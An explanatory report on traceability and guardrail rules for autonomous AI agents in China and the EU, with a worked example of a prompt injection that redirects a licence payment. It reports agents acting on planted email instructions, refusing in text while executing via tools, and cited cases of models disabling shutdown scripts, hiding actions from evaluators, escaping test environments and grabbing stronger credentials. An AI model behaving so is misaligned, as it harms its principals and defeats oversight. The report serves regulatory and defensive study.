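# Traceability and behavioural guardrail requirements for autonomous AI agents

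## What traceability and guardrail requirements are

Traceability and guardrail requirements are rules for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps by choosing and carrying out actions, usually through other software. Traceability requirements oblige the people who build or run an agent to keep records that let someone work out later what it did, and guardrail requirements oblige them to prevent it from doing certain things. China set out its demands on agents in the Implementation Opinions, a policy document that three authorities issued on 8 May 2026. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Cyber security agencies and standards bodies have also been publishing guidance.

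### How an agent works

At the centre of most current agents is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. A model on its own can't send an email or delete a file. Ordinary software around the model does that (engineers call this software scaffolding, or a harness), and it runs the model in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described how this goes in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

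1. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to outside software, such as running a command or making a payment.
3. If the response is a tool call, the software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call.

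In Bolin's example, a user wants a diagram added to a project's README file. The model outputs a call to a command that prints the file, and the software runs the command and adds both the call and its result to the prompt under the same identifying number. A single user request can lead to hundreds of such calls. At the end, the user may see one sentence reporting that the diagram is in place, although the real product is the changed files on the machine.

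Memory is whatever the agent stores and reads back in later steps or sessions. Permissions are the accounts, files and systems that the agent's credentials give it access to, and they limit the damage it can do. Some agents can also start other agents and give them parts of the task.

The model only outputs a request for an action, and the software carries it out. The natural place to log or refuse an action is therefore between the request and its execution. In practice, coverage is uneven. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but tools that a user connects from elsewhere run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

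The growing prompt is a poor record, even though it holds every request and result in order. When it gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, part of which is encrypted and unreadable to the user. Even a complete prompt doesn't establish who had the right to ask for the task.

### Why a chatbot's records and limits fall short

A chatbot's transcript records nearly everything that happened in an incident. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of 23 experts on reporting security incidents. They write that an incident with a conventional AI system may involve only one input and one output, while an agent's incident unfolds across a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and effects on its surroundings. The text that misled the agent may exist only briefly, in a prompt that nobody saved.

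An agent's transcript can reveal little about an incident. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a company that gives an agent broad write access so it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply the patch on all machines and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. A transcript would show a routine-sounding request and a report of success, but the evidence of what the insider did on the network would be gone.

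The weakness that comes up most often in this field is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. The attack works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel, and an agent that handles email, for example, has to read what strangers send it. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, a paper on a popular open-source agent, pointed out that malicious text that might corrupt a text-only system's answer can steer an agent into fetching secrets or transferring data. Agents can also do harm without an attacker. An agent that misunderstands a vague request may use its owner's privileges to delete the wrong files, whereas a chatbot would give a bad answer.

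EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows how missing records make a failure hard to diagnose. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the public advisories don't establish why the attack worked. The model may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own, or it may have told them apart and complied anyway. These faults probably need different repairs, and outsiders would need the activity logs and the model's written reasoning to determine which one occurred.

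Guardrails built for chatbots can fail when a model acts through tools, because safety training usually teaches the model to refuse in words. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models in *Mind the GAP* and found that every one sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out through a tool call. With standing instructions that stressed safety, 219 such cases remained. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that, at worst, a model acted on 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. Four of the five models showed a weaker internal refusal signal while selecting actions, but in most of those four, restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls.

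Refusal training can still be useful for agents. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reported a small pilot in which researchers trained models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals, plus 80 ordinary exchanges. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the refusals carried over to tool use without degrading normal behaviour. In other combinations, the training made two models stop calling their tools even for harmless requests.

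Better refusal training also wouldn't help a model recognize a forbidden payment. Refusal training covers requests that are harmful on their face, and a request to pay an invoice is not. Whether a payment is forbidden depends on who asked for it, how much they allowed and whose account receives it, and a model often can't establish any of that from the text it is given.

### Definitions and purposes

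Full traceability is the ability to reconstruct what an agent did, on whose authority, and with which model, data and settings. It relies on an event log, which is an automatic, time-ordered record of what a system received, did and returned. A trace is the set of linked log entries for one task, including entries for any work that one agent passed to another. A behavioural guardrail is a technical measure that prevents, blocks or interrupts actions an agent is not allowed to take. One example is a policy engine, software outside the model that checks each action against written rules before the agent takes it.

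Much of the current thinking goes back to January 2024, when Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, argued that societies would need to know where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They examined three measures:

- **Agent identifiers** show the other party that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. An identifier could be as simple as a line in the header of a request to a website. It could also lead to an "agent card" with details such as the agent's permissions, its user and the company running it.
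- **Real-time monitoring** looks for problematic behaviour while it is happening, so that the company running the agent can step in. It might pause a large transaction until the user confirms it, much as a bank does with a suspicious card payment.
- **Activity logs** keep certain inputs and outputs for later investigation.

Chan and colleagues stopped short of calling for immediate adoption, partly because of the risk of surveillance. An agent's activity passes through a central intermediary, which can make it easier to watch than a person's, and they warned that governments or the companies running agents might abuse this access.

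The same records and limits can also serve a government's political aims. A log of an agent's actions for someone largely records that person's affairs, and software that can block a payment can also block subjects the authorities dislike. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) listed "strengthening ideological guidance" first among the drafters' concerns, ahead of the balance between development and security.

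These measures serve several purposes that people tend to conflate, and each has different requirements. *Reconstructing an incident* requires a complete log of everything the model took in, but with that log an investigator can do it a month later without losing anything. *Assigning responsibility* requires proof of identity and authority, which even a perfect list of actions may lack. Pustozerova and colleagues want the record to show whether an agent was using a particular person's permissions or acting under its own identity, since the first may point to a misused account and the second to an agent with too much access.

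Detecting misconduct in time to stop it needs speed but doesn't strictly need storage. Chan and colleagues distinguished a messaging service's filter, which can delete a harmful message at once, from an archive of chats. But monitoring finds only what someone can recognise on the spot, and agents can act faster than people can watch. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) says that agents, unlike human employees, can automatically produce detailed records of their own work, but that they operate too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

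Preventing misconduct requires a check that runs before the action and can refuse it. Cartagena and Teixeira found that enforcing rules while the agents were running reduced information leaks in all six models, with no detectable drop in the models' attempts at forbidden calls. This suggests that the protection came from the enforcement, not from the models making fewer attempts.

A firm can serve one of these purposes well and the rest badly. For example, it can have a complete log of a theft and still not recover the money. If a guardrail blocks an attack without recording it, the firm won't know that anyone is attacking it.

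### An example: the licence renewal

For example, an employee might tell a firm's AI purchasing agent to renew a software licence and allow it to spend up to €5,000. The firm is called the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts, and giving the agent this limited authority is called delegation.

The purchasing agent opens an email from the supplier about the renewal, which costs €4,800. Somebody has planted an instruction in the email telling AI systems to pay into a new bank account. The purchasing agent treats the instruction as part of its task. It has no access to the bank, so it delegates the payment to a payment agent, giving it the amount and the new account number. The payment agent sends the €4,800 to the wrong account. The employee gets a message saying the licence fee is paid.

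The spending limit did not stop the payment because the amount was within it. A rule that allowed payments only to the account already on file for that supplier would have stopped the transfer. An alert on the first payment to any account might have caught it while the bank could still recall the money.

The logs may not look alarming either. The purchasing agent's log shows an email and a delegated task, and the payment agent's log shows a request from a trusted agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe two related scenarios. In one, an attacker exploits a procurement agent's privileges to approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. In the other, several agents jointly handle a payment or update a record, and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent or design choice caused an error.

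Going by the evidence that Ezell and colleagues and Pustozerova and colleagues recommend keeping, an investigator would want to ask:

- Who authorised the purchase, from which supplier, up to what sum and until when?
- What text did the purchasing agent take in before it delegated the payment, and where did each part come from?
- Did any of the planted text get into the agent's memory, where it could steer later tasks?
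- Which model and version was running, under what standing instructions and settings?
- What reasoning did the model write between reading the email and delegating the payment? (Such reasoning is useful evidence, but it isn't always a faithful account of what produced the action.)
- What exactly did the purchasing agent pass to the payment agent, and did the spending limit and the name of the intended payee go with it?
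- Whose credentials did the payment agent use at the bank?
- Which checks ran before the payment, what did each one return, and did any person approve it?
- What did the bank's software send back?
- Could either agent, or the attacker, have changed the logs or kept something out of them?

The firm holds only some of the answers. The bank, the supplier or the company that runs the model holds the others, and may not keep them for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored no data unless the law required it. If the real supplier waits two months before chasing its invoice, the firm's own log may be the only one left.

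## What China asks of AI agents

Article 23 of China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to monitor and record how their networks run and what security incidents occur, and to keep the related network logs for at least six months. (This was Article 21 until amendments took effect on 1 January 2026.) A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one, so the duty covers nearly every company that might run an agent. If the firm in the licence example were in China, it would already have to keep some of its logs for longer than the supplier's two-month wait.

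The logging duty in Article 23 dates from 2017, and lawmakers didn't write it with agents in mind. A server's record of when the payment agent connected to the bank would probably count as a network log, but it wouldn't show the email that misled the purchasing agent or the spending limit the employee set. Article 23 contains nothing about prompts, tool calls or delegated authority, so a firm could comply and still be unable to reconstruct the theft.

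The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued the Implementation Opinions with the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Opinions deal directly with agents, which they define as intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. Most of the 38 numbered points promote the industry, including 19 that describe uses the government wants to encourage, such as power dispatching and courtroom paperwork. Point 4 covers the registration of agents, and points 5 to 14 cover security and oversight.

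### Firm and tentative wording in the Opinions

Some verbs in the Opinions are much stronger than others. The table sorts the points on records and conduct by their wording in the full English translation in *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article.

| Point | Firm wording | Tentative wording |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Registration and identity | None on identity | Study the architecture of an "intelligent internet"; explore platforms that register agents and manage their digital identities; research identity systems |
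| 6. Decisions | Define three classes of decision; ensure that users keep the final say and that agents stay within their authorisation | None |
| 7. Conduct and traceability | Develop embedded rules and behavioural guardrails | Explore blockchain and related technologies to make behaviour verifiable and traceable in key applications |
| 10. Interception | Improve early warning and intervention; strengthen joint human and machine review, interception and blocking | None |
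| 11. Tiers of risk | Regulators decide where agents may be used in sensitive sectors, and apply filing, testing and recall there | None |

Even the firm wording binds companies less than an English reader might think. Geopolitechs translates one phrase as "innovation-driven development shall be upheld", while Sinocism, another newsletter on China, uses "we will adhere to". The Chinese phrase has no "shall" or "we", only a verb without a subject. Chinese policy documents are usually written this way, which often leaves it unclear whether a company, a ministry or a research institute is supposed to act. Point 11 is clearer than most about who should act, but it names regulators.

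Point 6, the most specific of the five, divides decisions into three classes: those only the user may make, those the agent may make once the user has authorised it, and those the agent may make by itself. The boundaries and permissions for each class must be defined. Users also have the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them.

The authorities didn't specify which decisions belong in which class. Geopolitechs gives examples of what product teams will now have to decide, such as whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files or submit government forms.

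In the licence renewal, the agent's €4,800 payment to the thief was within its authority if the employee had authorised it to spend up to €5,000, but not if the employee had authorised up to €5,000 *to this supplier*. A rule against exceeding authorisation therefore needs a precise record of what the user authorised, which point 6 doesn't require. Timing also limits the user's final say, because a user can undo a calendar entry the next morning, but a veto over a bank transfer does little once the money has left.

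**Guardrails and traceability.** Point 7 is the part of the Opinions most relevant to this report. It calls for technologies such as embedded rules and guardrails so that agents operate lawfully in public, private and specialised settings. The traceability language is weaker: it only encourages exploring verifiable and traceable behaviour, and only in "key application scenarios", which the Opinions don't list. Point 7 names blockchain, a shared ledger that makes later changes to a record easy to detect, as one possible technology, but companies don't have to use it.

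The Opinions don't contain a general duty to log what an agent does. They don't specify which events to record, how long to keep the records or who may read them, so a company trying to comply with point 7 would have very little guidance.

**Interception and blocking.** Point 10 asks for better capabilities to review, intercept and block, with people and machines working together. It sets no threshold or time limit for intervening. Point 2, on developers' tools, covers detecting non-compliant behaviour, intervening, blocking it and, usefully, recovering from it. Recovery depends on records, since nobody can reverse an agent's changes without knowing what they were. The document doesn't make that connection, though it is a better argument for logging than any in point 7.

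**Registration.** The platforms in point 4 would let people search for agents and check each agent's declared capabilities. They would also hold information on each agent's developer, deployment, interface protocols and compliance certificates. This resembles a central directory of the agent cards that Chan and colleagues described. The Opinions use the word "explore" for this proposal and don't oblige any developer to register.

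**Sensitive sectors.** Under point 11, cyberspace authorities and the regulators of each sector decide which uses of agents to permit in "sensitive sectors and key industries". They can require filing (submitting product details to the authorities), testing and product recalls, in line with existing laws and standards. Lower-risk fields rely on self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

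The Opinions don't name the sensitive sectors, but Geopolitechs expects them to include finance, healthcare, government services, the courts and public security. The Opinions do give two examples of lower-risk fields, daily entertainment and office work. Sorting agents by sector could put a purchasing agent in the light tier because it looks like office software, even though its permission to trigger payments makes it dangerous.

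Recall also needs more thought than it gets in the text. A company can switch off an agent that runs on its own servers, but it can't easily recall an open-source agent that thousands of people have installed unless somebody knows where the copies are. A working register might help locate them, but the idea is still being explored.

Local governments are not much further along. In October 2026 four Beijing departments issued ten measures on agents, one of which aimed to "explore" tiered and classified supervision, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Ten measures to make agents more capable* (2026). Beijing had already completed filings for 259 large models and registered 195 AI products. The filed products included phone assistants from Xiaomi, Samsung and Doubao, so agents can come under existing filing rules.

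### Are the Opinions enforceable?

The Opinions are not enforceable by themselves. They have no effective date and set no penalties of their own. At the end, the three authorities promise to refine supporting policies, and the Cyberspace Administration's official said the same when reporters asked what would happen next.

The document is a set of opinions, which rank below laws, State Council regulations and formal ministry rules. Under Article 16 of the Administrative Penalty Law, documents at this level can't create administrative penalties, so a regulator would need a different legal basis to fine a company for a badly behaved agent. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), on the government's English website, calls the document "implementation guidelines".

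The Opinions are also separate from China's Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI services, which are formal rules for services that simulate a human personality and engage people emotionally, such as AI companions. Science and Technology Daily reported in October that Beijing's internet regulator was putting the Measures into practice. The two overlap a little, because point 5 of the Opinions also warns about emotional dependence among children and the elderly. But an agent that renews software licences would normally fall outside the Interim Measures.

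Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, reads the Opinions as a supporting document to the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025, which set a target of over 70% adoption for AI agents and new smart devices by 2027. *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* summarises Wang's view that the main audience is governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and the big platform companies, which now have rules for pilots, testing and rollout. That audience may follow the Opinions closely without any threat of a fine, since a state-owned bank, for example, doesn't usually treat a joint document from three central authorities as optional. The Opinions have much less practical effect on small private developers, at least until a regulator turns one of the points into a rule.

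### The device notice of November 2026

The industry ministry has since done this for one class of product. On 6 November 2026 it published a notice on phones, tablets, wearables and other telecoms devices with a pre-installed agent. The notice has more force than the Opinions because it builds on the network-access licence that a phone already needs before a company can sell it in China.

National Business Daily's *Strengthening network-access management of agent devices* (2026) reported the main conditions for agent devices. They must go through compatibility checks during network-access testing, along with an assessment of the risk that criminals will use them for fraud. Each device must stay consistent with what the ministry licensed, and its manufacturer must report any major change and submit to testing as required. Shanghai Securities News's *New access rules for agent devices* (2026)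 reported that developers must check the agent against every device and operating system it supports, and publish the list of compatible models in the product's settings.

Three other provisions bear more directly on traceability and conduct. People's Daily Online's *Agents preinstalled on phones must be licensed to work* (2026) describes them:

- Each agent on a device should have a unique identity code.
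- A manufacturer that upgrades an agent over the air has to submit a plan to the ministry and then a report on the upgrade. Experts evaluate it before the manufacturer can formally offer the service to users.
- App stores are to get app developers to declare, with an electronic signature, whether agents may operate their apps. Without that consent, an agent may not force its way in.

The upgrade rule could be valuable to investigators, because it would give the ministry a dated record of which version of an agent manufacturers had released. However, much of a phone agent's behaviour may come from a model in the cloud, which its developer can replace without updating the phone. The reported wording covers upgrades "through over-the-air updates and other methods", which doesn't clearly include such a replacement.

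The requirement for identity codes is worded less strictly than the requirement for testing. Manufacturers have to test "according to" the relevant standards, but agents should have a code "with reference to" them. The code identifies the agent, not the person who gave it the task, so by itself it wouldn't show who had authorised a payment.

The consent rule is a guardrail in the strict sense because it forbids a type of action even when the user asks for it. If a user told a phone agent to order lunch through an app whose developer had refused consent, the agent would have to decline. The rule protects apps from agents that click through their screens without permission. It also lets a large platform keep out rival companies' agents, which benefits the platform but may not benefit its customers.

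The three reports describe no duty to log an agent's actions. On the same day as the notice, however, the China Industrial Internet Research Institute warned about agents that find and use more powerful credentials without asking the user so that they can continue a task, according to People's Daily Online. This behaviour leaves no approval record, although it can trigger high-risk operations such as deletion. An identity code would help an investigator work out which agent was responsible, but only if another system had recorded the deletion.

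### Framework 3.0

Officials have published far more about the risks of agents than about the records agents should keep. The fullest account is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in Chinese and English on 14 September. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of SAC, which writes China's cybersecurity standards, prepared it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Earlier versions appeared in 2024 and 2025.

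Framework 3.0 treats agents as a risk category of their own and divides their risks into four groups:

1. *Identity and permissions.* Someone steals an agent's credentials or impersonates it, or its owner gives it too much access.
2. *Reasoning and planning.* The agent misunderstands what the user wants, strays from the task, or has its goal hijacked.
3. *Tool use.* An attacker takes over or poisons a tool, or contaminates the data that it returns.
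4. *Memory.* The agent keeps things it shouldn't, or an attacker plants or steals what it remembers.

The theft in the licence example would start with a hijacked goal, which belongs to the second group. If the purchasing agent saved the false account number for next time, the theft would also involve the fourth group. An investigator would need different evidence for each group, so the list is a reasonable starting point for deciding what to log.

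An appendix, 14 pages long in the English version, sets out an "Agentic AI risk management framework". A separate appendix covers how to grade AI risks, based on the setting in which people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. The response should match the grade. This grading is somewhat finer than the two tiers in the Opinions, and including capability helps with cases like the purchasing agent.

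The committee acknowledges that guardrails inside models are weak. It notes that developers of closed models design the safety mechanisms alone, under rules that outsiders can hardly audit, and that users of open-source models may remove, weaken or bypass such mechanisms. It also cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, hid their actions from evaluators, or escaped a test environment and broke into real systems.

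This is in tension with a view that Geopolitechs found to be common among Chinese experts in May. They considered many American fears about runaway agents overstated, because people could always impose hard limits through computing quotas, spending ceilings, access permissions and shutdown. The reports in Framework 3.0 suggest that shutdown isn't a hard limit if the agent can edit the script that performs it. They don't refute the experts' view, though, since a limit outside the model's reach may still hold.

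The framework is voluntary. In CCTV News's *AI safety governance is upgraded again* (2026), the state broadcaster's interviewer described it as guidance, not mandatory law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, agreed but called it a ruler that regulators could use to measure companies. This is one academic's opinion, not enforcement policy, but a firm that had ignored the framework would plausibly have a harder time with regulators after a serious incident.

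Measuring a company against that standard may be difficult for now. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, said in CCTV News's *Key points of AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional testing of how well safety guardrails work. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies was more positive, describing an assessment system that already combines company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. If Wang is right, the authorities are asking for guardrails before they have a settled way to judge how well they work.

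### Standards, conventions and a possible AI law

Much of the missing detail will have to come from technical standards. China published seven national standards on connecting agents in the first half of 2026. People's Daily Online lists their subjects as overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool calls. None of the seven is specifically about event logs, though logging rules would fit naturally in the ones on interaction and tool calls.

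Leida Finance's *AI agent standards move from models to interfaces* (2026) reported in October that the industry ministry had sought comments on plans for further standards. These would cover the classification of agent interfaces and the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools. The security rules could matter a lot because many tool calls pass through the protocol.

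Industry bodies have also written their own rules. The China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025), a group standard that companies adopt voluntarily, took effect on 10 October 2025, seven months before the Opinions. A draft guide on the security of agent interactions followed in July 2026, and an industry convention on agents in November. Neither the guide nor the convention creates a legal duty, but point 13 of the Opinions encourages this kind of self-regulation. Point 14 would add a voluntary credit rating, in which concealing defects could count against a firm.

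Point 3 of the Opinions supports mandatory standards, which are binding in China, for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security. If the authorities ever impose detailed logging duties on agents, those four sectors are the most likely starting points.

A general AI law will probably take longer. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on AI legislation, but by early December China had not passed such a law. Wang Xinrui thinks "small-incision" laws, each aimed at a typical risk, suit products that change this quickly. He expects policy documents and later legislation to settle the shared legal questions.

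## What the EU and other jurisdictions require

The European Union already has the kind of general AI law that China is still planning. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires companies to build automatic logging into high-risk AI systems and to keep the logs. These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. An online copy of the Act, under *Article 12*, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, such as a medical device.

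### When an agent is high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the European Commission explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply to it. The logging duties apply only if the agent is also high-risk, which can happen in two ways:

- **Annex I** lists EU product-safety laws. An agent is high-risk if it is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess it. An agent that adjusts a patient's insulin would probably qualify.
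- **Annex III** lists eight sensitive areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement, with specific uses in each. An agent that filters job applications or scores people for credit would qualify.

The purchasing agent in the licence example fits neither list. Annex III doesn't cover renewing software or paying suppliers, however much money the agent can move, so the firm wouldn't have to log any of the agent's actions. China's tiers have a similar weakness. Under the AI Act, most AI systems are in the same position as the purchasing agent. When the Commission made its original proposal, an estimated 85% of systems would have faced no requirements.

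A general-purpose agent can become high-risk without any change to its code. Suppose a manager at the firm tells the purchasing agent to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use takes on the duties of its provider, the party that places a system on the market. The firm might then be responsible, without realising it, for building logging into software it had only bought. That alone would make it sensible to restrict the agent to its original purpose.

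Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that don't materially influence decisions, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task. *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, a Help Net Security article by a developer, says this exemption is hard to justify for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results. That seems right for most agents, though one that only converts CVs into a standard format might qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so most systems that rank applicants can't use it.

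Agents outside the high-risk class still face some rules. The Commission points to the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, which have applied since February 2025 and may require safeguards in an agent's design. Companies that provide the most powerful models must also consider the models' autonomy and use in agents when managing risks. None of these rules requires anyone to log an agent's actions.

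A high-risk system that is on the market before the start date generally comes under these duties only if it later changes significantly. Companies update agents so often that few may stay exempt for long.

### Logging, retention and oversight

The logging rule itself, which the Commission reproduces in the European Commission's *Article 12* page of its online guide, is short. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The log has to capture events that are relevant to three purposes:

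1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification (roughly, an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its purpose);
2. helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market;
3. helping the deployer, the party using the system under its own authority, monitor how it operates.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd. Those logs must show when each period of use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Providers of every other high-risk system have to work out for themselves which events are relevant.

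Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs for as long as is appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial firms keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires of them.

Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. This limit matters a lot for agents because an agent may run entirely on its provider's servers, and the provider may rent the model from another company. The deployer then has few logs to keep, and the model company may be neither provider nor deployer of the agent. Article 13 helps a little by requiring the instructions for a high-risk system to explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret its logs, but it doesn't entitle the deployer to everything the model company holds.

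**Human oversight.** Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think the system presents a risk.

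Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks and level of autonomy, but it does not require a person to approve each of an agent's actions. A stop button, like the user's final say in China's Opinions, comes too late for a payment that has already gone through. A regulator could therefore reasonably argue that an agent must get a person's approval before doing anything irreversible.

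The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification. Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although legislation can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider this disproportionate. Article 12 requires the log to identify those people. The Act ties no other restriction so closely to a record, and the same design would suit large payments.

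**Penalties.** A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, Article 99(6) sets the ceiling at the *lower* figure, although Help Net Security's guide applies the higher one to firms of every size. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €60,000.

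### What Article 12 leaves open

Article 12 doesn't specify a log format or require a tamper-evident log, meaning one in which later changes or deletions can be detected, though commercial guides often claim that it requires tamper evidence. Help Net Security's guide is more careful than most. Its author, who is building a tool that signs log entries, concedes that Article 12 doesn't contain the word "tamper-proof", but argues that a log someone could alter undetected has no value as evidence and that any properly signed chain of entries would satisfy Article 12's aim.

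Both claims go too far. Courts and regulators routinely rely on ordinary business records, and an editable log is still evidence, though weaker than a sealed one. A signed chain can also fail Article 12 completely if it leaves out the events that matter. The worry about tampering is still reasonable, as the case of the insider who had an agent clean up the firewall logs shows. Article 12 doesn't require companies to make their logs tamper-evident, though they may have excellent reasons to do so.

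Two technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical foundation for logging in any AI system, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the Act. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Companies can comply in other ways, but they would have to demonstrate compliance themselves.

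The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups the triggers for logging under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Operational triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. Monitoring triggers include unwanted bias and model drift, a gradual change in a model's performance. A typical log entry has a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data and a severity marker.

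The draft requires a company to choose which events to log according to risk, but doesn't impose a fixed structure. The company must justify its criteria in the technical documentation, which must also cover failures such as the log running out of memory. According to the draft, nobody can fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and the answer changes over time.

The draft requires an organisation to identify what it needs to protect the integrity of its logs. It lists checking that nobody has altered them among the processes that logging "can include". VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, covers the later clauses on content and access. These require logs to include detailed information about errors, including retries and fallbacks, and to record user identities where privacy permits. Outsiders may have access only if they hold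 the right permissions and can store the logs securely and delete them when they no longer need them.

The European draft **prEN 18229-1**, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is more specific about what the log is for. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of how a system was functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is considerably narrower than reconstructing what an agent did and on whose authority. The purchasing agent would pass both checks, because it was the version the firm had bought and it was paying a supplier's invoice, as intended.

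The draft also defines harm as only injury, damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these. The theft of a licence fee would probably not qualify, so even a high-risk agent could comply with the standard and still leave a poor record of such a theft.

Other parts of the draft would help with agents. Its definition of an "event" includes an expected change that does not happen, so a missing approval could belong in the log. If a harm would be irreversible, companies must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which for a medical agent could mean years. Companies must also keep reassessing which events they log. But the draft's opening examples of events, such as temperature readings, processor use and data quality, suit a factory sensor better than an agent that sends emails.

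Neither standard can yet give companies legal certainty. ISO/IEC 24970 is further along, and Smith reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's project page, now labels the international text "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still lists the European version as a final draft. prEN 18229-1 went out to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties begin. Any delay in citing the standard would leave companies less time.

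### What a regulator expects in practice

Companies that can't wait for the standards can look at the record-keeping guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency. The guide came out of a Spanish pilot scheme for testing AI under supervision and isn't legally binding, but it shows how an authority that will supervise compliance with the Act thinks companies should decide what to log.

AESIA starts from the company's list of risks. For each measure it takes against a risk, the company should decide whether it needs to record an event as evidence, and document that decision. The company then sets the record's purpose and scope, chooses the fields and names the people responsible. An investigator could therefore check why the company left something out of its log.

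The guide lists 19 types of information that AI records often contain. Several would have helped in the licence example:

- the identity of the user or system behind the event;
- the model, its version and its settings;
- the input data and where it came from, which would point to the supplier's email;
- the outputs, with the time of each action;
- authentication and authorisation;
- links to other records, which could connect the purchasing agent's log to the payment agent's.

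The list doesn't include tool calls or the limits a person set when delegating a task. A company could fit both under broader headings, such as the context in which a record is created, but only if it already knew they mattered.

In AESIA's worked example of an AI system that helps decide promotions, the record would include who took each action, each candidate's profile and scores, the final decision with its justification, and any alert about a discriminatory pattern. In its insulin system example, the record would include each dose and the patient's glucose level before and after it. Recording the state of the world before and after an action is a good idea for agents generally, since it shows what the action changed.

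For storage, the guide recommends spare servers, access controls and a record of who has viewed the logs, from where and with what level of permission. Any deletion must be authorised and documented, and records involved in legal proceedings must be kept until their destruction is authorised. AESIA wants records to be free from tampering by unauthorised users, but it doesn't prescribe signatures or any other technique.

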